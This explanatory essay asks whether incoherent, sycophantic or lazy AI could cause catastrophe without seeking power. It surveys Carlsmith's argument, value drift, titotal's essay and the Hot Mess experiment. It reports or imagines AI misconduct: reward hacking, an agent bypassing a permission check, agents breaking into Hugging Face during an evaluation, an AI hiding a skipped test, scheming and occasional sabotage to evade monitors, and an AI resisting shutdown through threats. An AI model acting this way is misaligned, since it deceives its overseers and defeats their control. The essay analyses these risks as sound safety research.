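# Catastrophic risk from incoherent or sycophantic AI that does not seek power

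## What it means for AI to be dangerous without seeking power

The best-known argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe is about power-seeking, which means trying to gain or keep resources, access or influence because they help with almost any further goal. It holds that very capable systems with the wrong goals would work against the people who built them, and might win. But AI systems can also fail without seeking power, by flattering the people who rely on them, acting erratically, or handing in careless work that looks finished. Some sceptics of an AI takeover expect future systems to fail mainly in these ways. Even if they are right, it is an open question whether such failures could do as much harm as people fear from a takeover.

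### The argument from power

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the argument into six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. The first two are that by 2070 people will be able to build a certain kind of AI system and will have strong reasons to do so. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, hacking or political strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would affect those plans. The third premise is that such systems will be much harder to build if they must never seek power in unintended ways than if they do seek it but still look attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power with very large effects, which Carlsmith suggests means more than $1 trillion of damage in all. The fifth is that the problem will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly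 all of humanity, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance of all six coming true at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% in May 2022.

A system with the wrong goals could seek power even if its designers never gave it a desire for power. Money, computing capacity and staying switched on are useful for nearly every purpose, so a system that plans well and understands its situation has a reason to pursue them whatever its goal. Philosophers call this claim instrumental convergence. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of the debate, gives the example of a system whose goal is to prove theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs. The system need not be conscious. Saying that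 it "wants" power is shorthand, and for Carlsmith it is enough that the system behaves so much like a planner that people can predict its behavior by treating it as one.

Power-seeking also changes the kind of damage. Carlsmith calls the harm from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown passive. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not actively resist the clean-up, as a capable power-seeking system would. As an example of an AI system that does harm without seeking power, Carlsmith describes one that runs the electrical grid for two towns. Because of a flaw in its objectives, it sends electricity to only one of them in certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system does not break into other computers to get more capacity or resist the engineers who come to replace it. Carlsmith therefore thinks it much less dangerous than a system that would.

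Competition between companies, and plain disbelief in the risk, are two of the reasons that Bales and colleagues give why people might deploy a dangerous system anyway. Another is deceptive alignment, in which a system appears safe during development and turns dangerous in use. The broader word for such conduct is scheming: covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective while appearing to cooperate. A schemer needs an objective to hide, and the wider argument also needs AI systems to have goals of some kind. Bales and colleagues think that this assumption may deserve more scrutiny than it has had. (Eric Drexler, whom they cite, argues that people can and should build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense.)

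### AI systems that help to build AI systems

Carlsmith set aside the complication of an AI system building another whose objectives differ from its own. AI companies have since made AI a routine part of building AI. A mild form of the practice is years old. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

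The scale of AI's work at AI companies is new. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. Claude also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged, and runs experiments towards goals that people have set. By August Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Leading here means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. *Research acceleration* (2026), by the rival company OpenAI, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks)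 for every workday of human labour.

People still make the large decisions. OpenAI's staff set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. They also stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say they know of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

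The more of this work AI does, the more room there is for value drift, an unintended change in what AI systems aim at or care about from one version or generation to the next. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism by analogy with evolution. In each round of improvement, an updating process proposes changes to the system, an evaluator guides the choice among them, and the selected change becomes part of the next version. Nothing in that cycle guarantees that the selected change is safe. In the paper's example, a coding agent finds a way around a permission check. If the agent keeps no record of the trick, the problem doesn't spread. But if it stores the trick as a reusable skill, earns a high score for the work and uses the skill again, a later model that trains on those records may learn the same shortcut without anyone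 intending to teach it.

The evaluator can drift too. If developers revise it using outputs it approved earlier, its blind spots may deepen with each round. AI already does some of this judging. For example, Anthropic uses a Claude judge to measure how often Claude succeeds at coding tasks. A model can also pick up a trait from data generated by another model, even when the trait isn't visible in the data, which researchers call subliminal learning.

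No one knows how much value drift happens in practice. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which targeted training changed a model's behaviour much more broadly, but note that these results alone do not establish that values drift across successive updates. Anthropic raises the possibility that today's rare cases of misalignment (behaviour that comes from the wrong objectives) could compound as models build their successors, but also that models will find solutions people have missed.

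On the standard argument, drift is dangerous because it could end in a wrong goal, and a wrong goal leads to power-seeking. Sceptics think drifting systems would instead become incoherent, sycophantic, or simply noisier, with mistakes in every direction. Incoherent systems act in ways that serve no stable goal (researchers also measure a narrower quantity, the share of a model's error that comes from variance). Sycophantic systems tell people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. The sceptics find this prospect reassuring because none of these outcomes would make the systems seek power.

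### Approval, reward hacking and oversight

One clear source of sycophancy is the way developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task without being told how to do it and receives a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In chess, the rules of the game determine the score, but advice has no such rules, so developers ask human raters to compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for far more answers than people could ever read. The training therefore rewards approval, which overlaps imperfectly with truth and usefulness. Similarly, a tutor paid according to pupils' star ratings has good reason to explain things clearly, but also has reason to praise weak essays.

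Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure of success without doing the task the measure stands for. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they close, some of them will hang up on difficult callers. Bales and colleagues describe a well-known AI case in which designers rewarded a system for collecting points in a boat-racing video game, expecting that points would go with winning. The system steered the boat in circles to keep collecting points and did not try to win the race.

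Even with a sensible reward, a system can learn a habit that makes no sense outside its training. In another experiment that Bales and colleagues describe, researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters during training, and kept collecting them in places without monsters.

The usual safeguard is an overseer, the person, team or system that judges an AI's work and decides whether to trust, correct or deploy it. Oversight is weak where the overseer cannot see what matters. A homeowner can see that a new lamp lights up, but not whether the electrician left dangerous wiring behind the plaster. Oversight is also harder when there is too much work to check. Anthropic describes human review of code as a new bottleneck. The company also screens every action its internal agents take before they carry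 it out. The Business Times reports that this screening involved more than a billion decisions in August, far more than any staff could read. About one in 47,000 actions was blocked, or over 21,000 that month.

Different failures can look identical to an overseer. Suppose a company asks an AI system to test its next model for dangerous behaviour, and the system reports that the model passed every test, though one test never ran. The system may have been scheming, and hidden the gap because it wanted the model released. It may have been sycophantic, and told the team the good news it was plainly hoping for. It may have learned in training that graders score complete-looking reports highly, which would be reward hacking. The report might be slop, meaning work that looks sound but isn't, produced without any intent to deceive. Or the system could have been incoherent, and would have mentioned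 the gap on another run. The cause matters a great deal for what the team should do next, because a schemer would keep hiding the gap when the team came back to check. In every case, though, the team is about to release a model that it wrongly believes passed every test.

### How large a failure has to be

Catastrophe means deaths on a mass scale or an irreversible loss of human control. Anything smaller is an accident or a harm. Bales and colleagues set a similar threshold of globally devastating harm or threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. They note that self-driving cars have killed pedestrians, and that such deaths, though tragic, fall well short of this threshold. A chatbot's fawning advice and a software failure that costs a company millions also fall short. Such losses can be grave, but they are bounded because somebody notices, the maker can withdraw or repair the product,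 and society can still learn from what happened.

Carlsmith sets a higher threshold, which is the loss of humanity's long-term potential. An accident that killed a million people would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but it would probably leave that potential intact. If a system does not seek power, Carlsmith finds it hard to see why people would fail to contain the problem before it reached an existential scale. That may well be right, but a problem contained below that scale could still kill a great many people.

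Whether an AI system seeks power is a separate question from whether its failure can do very large harm. A weak program that tries and fails to copy itself to a second machine is seeking power but hurts nobody, while a system that runs a power grid might hurt a great many people without seeking anything. The size of the harm in the second case depends on what the system can already control or access, and people expand that control and access for their own reasons. Bales and colleagues mention that armed forces might hand control of drones to AI because it is useful. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI research agents inside the leading companies already have insider access to the most sensitive code, data and models. The companies granted the agents that access to get work done.

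### Three routes to catastrophe

An AI's failures could grow into a catastrophe in three ways even if it does not seek power. One is that an AI that tells overseers what they want to hear could lead them to trust or release a system they would otherwise have stopped.

AI that does not seek power could also cause a catastrophe by accident. Erratic agents with wide access to infrastructure, weapons or computer networks could do damage faster than people can stop it, perhaps because many copies of one model make the same mistake at once.

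The remaining route is through safety research. If companies rely on AI to work out whether the next, more capable system is safe, and its research is convincing but wrong, they may deploy a dangerous system believing it is safe. That system might then seek power, even if the AI systems used to evaluate it never did.

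## The argument that lazy, flattering AI could not end the world

In October 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published an essay, "How AI may become deceitful, sycophantic... and lazy", on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many contributors worry about an AI takeover. It replied to Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who had argued that some AI systems will learn to scheme and may go on to disempower or destroy humanity. Titotal accepts that AI systems will deceive people, but doubts that this will lead to either outcome. Most human deception serves small aims, as when people call in sick to get a day off or try to look busy when they aren't. If AI deceives people for similar reasons, titotal thinks, it could do society a lot of damage but is very unlikely to wipe out humanity.

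### The mouse in the maze

Titotal uses a story about mice to explain where such AI would come from. A researcher who wants to breed good maze-solvers puts cheese at the far end of a maze and times how long the cheese takes to disappear, but can't watch the mouse. Some walls have gaps. A mouse that squeezes through one reaches the cheese in seconds, while a mouse that learns the proper route takes much longer. The researcher keeps the faster mouse, and after enough rounds has a colony that cannot solve mazes. Blocking one gap doesn't help much if there are others.

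The mouse's shortcut is a case of reward hacking. In AI development, cost and speed add to the pressure towards such shortcuts. If two models look equally good at coding, but one costs twice as much to train and takes twice as long to answer, the company will probably drop the slower, more expensive model, even if only that model does the work properly.

Titotal's evidence includes a 2025 test in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave an agent programming tasks that would take a person about an hour. The agent's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but developers who read the passing code found none of it fit to use without repairs. Similar complaints continued in 2026. In April, Stella Laurenzo, a director in the chipmaker AMD's AI group, audited nearly 7,000 sessions of Anthropic's coding tool and concluded that it had become "lazy". According to Fortune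 (2026), she found that it stopped reasoning too early and avoided responsibility, among other problems.

Titotal gives four reasons why lazy, flattering AI would not end the world even if it became the norm. They concern its goals, the effort that conquest takes, the AI's uselessness to terrorists, and the pace of progress.

### Goals smaller than the world

Ngo and Bales expect advanced AI to acquire broad goals, because training strengthens goals that are useful in many settings. A goal of cutting down trees in general can guide a system anywhere, whereas a goal of cutting down one particular tree is useful only where that tree stands. Titotal replies that the general goal lasts only until the system cuts down a tree in somebody's back garden and the owner sues the company. After that, wanting to cut down garden trees is a handicap. The system could go after them in secret, but that takes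 cunning and carries risk, so a system that leaves private gardens alone will outcompete it. Long-range planning is a similar handicap, because a Go-playing system that works on becoming the best player in ten thousand years will lose to one that concentrates on the current game.

The argument does not rule out an AI that seeks some power. An office worker may play politics to protect a job, and a greedy person may try to make billions of dollars, but titotal points out that both are far easier than taking over the world and far less likely to get the person killed.

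Some philosophical work supports titotal here. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough for the argument from power-seeking. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states the claim in terms of decision theory and finds at least some truth in it, but adds that it may not predict much because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power.

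In a later comment on the forum, titotal observes that people now run huge numbers of fairly capable agents on the internet, often without supervision, and that the share that seek to conquer the world looks like "almost zero". This counts against the boldest forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about future systems. Today's agents would presumably fail if they tried to take over, and a system that understood this would have little reason to try, whatever its goals were.

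The garden example has its own weakness, since it depends on the owner noticing the missing tree. People do notice missing trees, but titotal's account of how AI becomes lazy depends on overseers who miss things, as the researcher misses the gap in the wall. Training discourages overreach that somebody catches. If a system scores better by using access that nobody meant it to have, and nobody catches it, training will encourage overreach.

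A system might also come into conflict with people over small wants. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes a scenario in which a powerful AI, Alex, has drives that are easy to satisfy: reward, approval and its own continued existence. Alex sometimes subverts its developers' control to get more of these, and this escalates step by step into a takeover. Such an escalation might begin when a system hides a bad result. It then has a reason to keep people away from its records, and later to keep control of the machines that hold them.

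Titotal imagines something similar on a smaller scale, in which an AI stashes money, hires people to protect it and uses threats to stop outsiders from prying. In this scenario, the AI would go no further once people found it easier to tolerate than to destroy. That may be right, but if people can no longer risk switching a system off, they may already have lost control of it permanently, which would be a catastrophe even if nobody died.

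### The effort of conquest

Titotal next argues that conquering the world is extraordinarily hard. In one doom scenario Titotal has analysed, an AI secretly develops two kinds of nanotechnology, which may be centuries away, and then kills everyone on Earth at the same moment. A lazy AI would not attempt something so difficult. A flattering one might also hold back because its makers have shaped it to please people and deleted versions that annoyed them, so it may have become averse to plans that would anger eight billion people.

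But this kind of laziness is selective. As titotal says, a researcher who sealed every gap in the maze would force the mouse to learn the whole maze. An AI with the same kind of training could skimp on work that nobody checks and still work very hard wherever a score depends on the result. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has observed such skimping in recent models.

AI systems can also put a lot of effort into cheating. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic saw reward hacking in recent training runs, and predicts that heavier use of reinforcement learning will make it worse. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked.

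So the protection comes less from laziness than from nobody giving an AI a high score for conquering the world. This supports titotal's argument, since conquest would be long and risky, with no reward along the way. The point has less force against short steps, such as taking over a computer or switching off a monitoring system, which could raise a score within a single task. Large plans also take less effort as AI improves, and one that would exhaust any group of human conspirators might be modest work for ten thousand copies of a fast model.

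Flattery offers even less protection, because a sycophantic system tries to please whoever is using it. If a head of government hopes to hear that a war would be short, the system might well say so, and the anger of the millions of people on the other side would not affect its answer.

### The terrorist's yes-man

Titotal considers people who misuse AI a greater threat than AI that goes rogue, but thinks AI's laziness would reduce this threat too. A plot to kill or dominate on a vast scale has to be secret, so it can involve only a few people, who are unlikely to have all the expertise they need. They would have to get the rest from AI. A lazy, flattering AI would do everything it could to convince them that it had designed a brilliant biological weapon, without having done the work. The plotters would release the weapon and perhaps kill a handful of people in a market square. Each such failure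 would also warn others and make the next attempt harder.

This works only if the plotters can't tell good work from bad. That may be true for a biological weapon, which a small group would struggle to test in secret, but it is much less likely for an attack on computers. An attacker finds out at once whether a program for breaking into a network works. Developers can use the same quick feedback in training, so AI should become good at this sort of work.

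Even with biology, the argument depends on AI staying bad at the science, and companies have strong reasons to make it better for doctors and drug developers. If they succeed, something other than the AI's incompetence will have to stop terrorists from using it to make biological weapons.

titotal admits that AI incompetence would also hurt people with good intentions. A charity might ask an AI to improve the health statistics of a region in Africa, and the AI might find clever ways to get people to falsify death records. A health agency that used AI to prepare for an epidemic would face the same problem, so it isn't obvious that attackers would lose more than defenders.

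### Slow progress where nobody can check

Finally, many accounts of AI takeover involve a period in which AI improves itself very quickly, and titotal thinks lazy AI makes this unlikely. To illustrate why, the essay presents two passages about quantum computing, and most readers cannot tell which one is real science. One comes from a peer-reviewed 2005 paper with hundreds of citations. The other is nonsense that someone without formal training in physics or mathematics produced with AI, and that five leading models had praised as a real scientific achievement.

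If people without expertise in physics tried to build an AI physicist, they would probably get a system that produces fraudulent science, since convincing jargon is easier to produce than a discovery and would earn the same approval. Better AI might make this worse, because a field that AI had invented would have no human experts, and nothing would stop the AI from producing impressive nonsense indefinitely.

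Titotal made an exception for areas such as parts of mathematics, where people can set objective tests and check the answers, and expected that progress there might be fast. This was a good forecast. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto known as a sceptic, gave three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. By February 2026 he expected to lose the bet, according to *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). In the same month a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts. Titotal's later comment on the forum mentions in passing that AI has started to solve the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions that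 each carry a million-dollar prize.

The other half of the forecast, that progress will be slow where checking is hard, is more difficult to judge. A commenter on the essay objected that experiments have shown weak models successfully supervising stronger ones, without the stronger model simply copying its supervisor's mistakes. This can happen because the stronger model may already have learned most of the skill in earlier training, so rough guidance is enough to bring it out. The commenter asked whether titotal thought such methods would stop working on more powerful AI, or would keep working but not well enough. Titotal did not answer in the thread.

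The objection is a good one, but these experiments have limits. Researchers have to run them on tasks whose answers they know, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the stronger model had outdone its supervisor. The kind of mistakes the supervisor makes also matters. A model can learn to ignore scattered errors, but if human judges consistently prefer confident prose to careful prose, a capable model can learn that preference.

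Even if these methods worked, they would not restore titotal's reassurance, which rested partly on slow progress in the fields where checking is hard. The methods would make AI less lazy and more honest in those fields, but they would also speed up progress there.

### The slopworld scenario

Titotal's essay still warns of a catastrophe if lazy AI systems held key government positions and coordinated large parts of the economy, making everything worse while every measure showed improvement. Titotal's earlier story, *Slopworld 2035*, follows this scenario to its conclusion.

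In the story, a company called Vastum replaces architects with a chatbot whose buildings look wonderful but are miserable to live in. Other industries follow, and the remaining experts spend their time patching mistakes. Airports lay off 90% of their air traffic controllers. Then an official asks a chatbot how to reform the armed forces and, on its advice, has AI tools help build a new warning system for nuclear attack. An AI code checker finds no errors. The system does very well in more than a million hours of simulation, and a chief executive asks a chatbot ten times whether connecting the warning system to the launch system is a good idea. A few months later, the warning system mistakes a cluster of balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

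The story isn't evidence that any of this will happen, and titotal thinks it is very unlikely. It would take better AI than existed at the time, a much more trusting public, and an elite powerful enough to ignore the backlash. Still, titotal thinks it is more likely than the usual stories of AI takeover, because the AI only has to be good enough to fool people and could be entirely well-meaning.

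Some evidence supports the idea that people are easy to fool. In another METR study that titotal cites, experienced programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since that study in 2025, but the programmers' misjudgement of their own work is still striking.

The checks in the story fail together. The code checker and the chatbot are both AI products and may share whatever blind spot produced the fault. Researchers call such mistakes correlated errors, meaning that they tend to occur together because they have a common cause. Ten checks with correlated errors may be little more reliable than one.

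### Very good at some things

The AI in *Slopworld 2035* is mediocre at nearly everything, which no longer describes real AI well. By 2026 the best systems were doing research-level mathematics, but people still disagreed about how well they handled work that has no clear test of success. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) treats the gap between AI's performance on easily tested work and on messier work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting when AI will match people at all tasks. The best attempts to measure this gap include simulated vending machines, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

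An AI with such uneven abilities is more worrying than a mediocre one. If it were bad at everything, people would soon learn not to rely on it. But an official who has watched it solve famous mathematical problems will be more inclined to take its advice on defence or the economy, although success in mathematics is poor evidence of reliability in those areas.

Unevenness also weakens the argument about slow progress, because much of the work of building stronger AI is easy to check. Developers can see whether code runs and whether a new training method raises a model's scores. Scores can mislead, and people still choose the direction of the research, so the need for hard-to-check judgement may still slow progress, as titotal expects. But it is at least as plausible that AI will speed up the parts of the work that have clear tests and do little to help people find out whether the resulting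 system is safe, which is much harder to check.

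## An experiment on whether AI errors are random or systematic

Sceptics predict that advanced AI will go wrong in incoherent ways, and researchers can test at least part of that prediction on existing systems. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the same questions and programming tasks at least 30 times and checked whether the models made the same errors each time. A system that pursues a wrong goal should make consistent errors, while errors that change from run to run look more like accidents.

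The team did the research in an Anthropic fellowship programme in summer 2025 and released the paper in January 2026. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted it for 2026. The team found that models' errors became less consistent the longer the models worked. They concluded that future AI may sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently, though this conclusion has held up less well than the measurement.

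### The survey behind the experiment

The idea came from an essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher who co-wrote the paper. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that the usual story of AI takeover assumes that a system much smarter than people will also be "supercoherent", meaning it will pursue a well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. Yet people, who seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, contradict themselves and sabotage their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory.

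To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four people listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. Nobody did both rankings, and Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them the hypothesis. Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and this was true among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike.

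Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and listed several weaknesses. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted coherence differently. They may also have mistaken plans they couldn't follow for a lack of any plan. For example, a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand less of what it is doing.

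Another of his caveats, more important for safety, is that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If capability grows tenfold while the coherent share halves, the agent still becomes five times as effective. A commenter on the essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, made the related objection that its reassurance seems to assume an agent can be harmed only by something more coherent than itself. That premise is hard to believe, since humans were rated in the survey as smart and rather incoherent, yet they have driven many simpler animals to extinction.

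### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

The 2026 paper replaced the raters' opinions with a measurement. Suppose a person who weighs 70 kg steps on a bathroom scale ten times. If the scale shows 73 kg every time, its error is all bias. If it shows anything from 66 to 74 kg and averages 70, its error is all variance. Statisticians have long split squared error into these two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

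Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

The measure runs from 0, when a model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes cancel out on average. It works for language models because they generate text partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question.

For example, if a question has four options and A is correct, the correct answer can be written as the list (1, 0, 0, 0). Model X always answers B, or (0, 1, 0, 0). This differs from the correct answer by 1 in two places, so the squared error is 1² + 1² = 2. Model X's answer never changes, so all of that error is bias.

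Model Y answers A 40% of the time and each of the other options 20% of the time. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which gives a bias² of 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. Its individual answers scatter around that average, at a squared distance of 0.48 for A and 0.88 for any other option, so the variance is 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.72. Variance therefore accounts for 0.72 of a total error of 1.2, or 60%.

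| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Model Y | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Model Y, averaging ten answers | 0.48 | 0.072 | 0.552 | 0.13 |

Averaging ten of Y's answers cuts their variance to a tenth, but averaging doesn't reduce X's error, because X gives the same wrong answer every time.

Hägele and colleagues used a cross-entropy version of the measure for most of their main results. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does, but the squared-error version showed the same patterns.

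### What the researchers tested

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family. They were strong reasoning models in the summer of 2025, but companies have since released several generations of better ones.

Two of the tests, GPQA and MMLU, were multiple-choice exams. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU covers school and university subjects. The researchers collected 30 answers to each question, three with each of ten different sets of worked examples placed before it. They usually asked a model to state how likely each option was to be correct, so that it could express doubt without having to guess. A check with 100 answers per question suggested that the overall estimates stabilize at about 30 answers, though the estimate for a single question may not.

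They also ran each model 30 times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. Automatic tests check whether a repair works, and the researchers applied the formula to each test's results. If a test fails on all 30 runs, the error is all bias, and if it fails on 15, the error is half bias and half variance.

The researchers also gave models a set of questions on topics such as being switched off or having their objectives changed. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this question as an example because it had one of the highest variances in the set.

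### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The most robust finding is that, on every task, the more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

Hard questions could explain this, since models reason for longer on them and might also guess more. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each question into those longer and those shorter than the median. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. On the programming tasks, too, runs with more actions scored about the same as runs with fewer, but their failures were less consistent.

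The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the wider spread of answers. A short chain of reasoning may be able to make only one or two options look plausible, while a long chain could lead to any of them. In that case, the spread would come from the questions and would be little evidence about the models.

The objection weakens the claim that longer thinking makes a model more erratic, but the correlation still holds and can be used to predict which runs will fail unpredictably. Another of the paper's results also weakens that claim. When the researchers deliberately gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that a larger budget gives models more chance to go back and correct themselves.

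### Larger models and the synthetic optimiser

The results on model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long a reference model reasoned about them, and compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easiest questions but higher error-incoherence on the hardest questions, even though they made fewer errors on the hardest ones.

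A larger model can make less total error and still have higher error-incoherence, because the measure is the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.4 and a variance of 0.4, and a larger one has 0.05 and 0.2. Total error falls from 0.8 to 0.25, but error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Something similar happened on the hard questions, where extra size reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers also found a rise on the hardest MMLU questions with Google's Gemma 3 models, but not with Meta's Llama 3.

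They also built an artificial test of the fear that AI will become a powerful optimiser before it learns the right goal. An optimiser here is a procedure that moves step by step towards the best available point, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The team wrote a simple one by hand, recorded 20,000 of its paths down a four-dimensional mathematical bowl, and trained small neural networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million adjustable parameters, to imitate its steps. Each network then had to find its own way down from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each.

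Larger networks followed the correct path for longer. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this as a sign that models learn the right target before they learn to reach it reliably, whereas the fear is that models will learn to pursue a target reliably before they learn the right one.

The test was very unlikely to support the fear, though, because every path in the training data led to the same lowest point. The networks never had a wrong target to learn. The variance is also of a different kind from that in the other tests. It comes from where the networks ended up when they began at different starting points. Repeat runs from the same starting point would have ended in the same place, because the networks always took their most probable next step.

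### Averaging as a remedy, and where it fails

If errors are random, averaging several answers to the same question should reduce them. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging left the bias unchanged but reduced the variance in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in a group. That reduction is expected for independent answers, because their deviations partly cancel.

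According to the paper, the remedy is impractical for agents that act in the world. Somebody can ask a model 32 times what a line of code does and compare the replies. But an agent that deletes a folder or sends a payment usually can't go back and try again, and every later step starts from the changed situation. Random errors therefore tend to build up over a long task unless something corrects them.

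An agent could instead hold a vote before each action. That would multiply the computation required, and it would work only if the wrong votes were scattered across different answers. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, subtract the share of votes for the most popular wrong answer from the share for the correct one. More votes make the correct answer more likely to win when the difference is positive and less likely when it is negative.

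For Model Y the difference is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so voting works. Suppose Model W answers A 40% of the time and B the other 60%. It is right as often as Y and has the same total error, but its difference is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the more of its answers are counted in the vote, the more likely B is to win.

Shen and Yao sampled 20 answers per question and looked at the questions where the majority was wrong. The wrong answers clustered on one option far more than chance would predict, and on many questions every wrong answer was the same. The clustering was stronger in larger models and in models built for reasoning. The result can't show how common clustering is overall, because they looked only at questions where the majority was wrong, and the majority was wrong partly because the wrong answers clustered.

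They also asked a small Qwen3 model to choose between an answer it had reached partway through its reasoning and its final one. It chose the final answer more than 95% of the time. On one set of questions, it never chose the earlier answer when only that answer was correct. Shen and Yao's remedy is to consult different models, which works to the extent that those models don't share the same errors.

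### The dispute on LessWrong

Soon after the paper appeared, the LessWrong contributor RobertM published *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. One of its main complaints is that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how large the errors are. For example, Model Z gives the correct answer, A, 99% of the time and B the remaining 1%. Its total error is only 0.02, but its error-incoherence is 0.99, so it counts as almost completely incoherent. Model X, which is always wrong, counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM asks why anyone should be reassured that a powerful system's few errors are mostly variance.

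Sohl-Dickstein replied that low bias would still be much better, because if a model sometimes pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, that goal would differ between copies and change over time.

RobertM also complained that the paper more or less assumes away scheming. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, arguing that a schemer consistently brings about an outcome its developers don't want, so its errors would count as bias. That is true if the schemer always does the same thing in the same situation. But suppose Model Z's answer B stands for an act of sabotage that it commits on one run in a hundred to avoid notice. Its error-incoherence is still 0.99. Another participant pointed out that acting at random is the best strategy in many contests, since goalkeepers soon learn which way to dive if a footballer always shoots penalties to the left.

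The word "coherence" caused much of the trouble. Most people would call an agent coherent if it sticks to a plan, but the paper measures only whether a model's errors are consistent across separate attempts. A co-author conceded that the term had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The co-author added that the team had not studied other kinds of coherence that matter for safety, such as whether the errors within a single run resemble one another. Consistency across different tasks is another kind, and according to *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent can lack a common strategy across tasks even if it behaves consistently whenever it repeats one of them.

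RobertM objected to the abstract's emphasis on settings where larger models were more incoherent, because in most experiments coherence had stayed the same or increased with size. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings showed a robust link between intelligence and error-incoherence. But those two were the 2023 opinion survey and the synthetic optimiser. Only the third setting tested real language models at different sizes, and its results were mixed.

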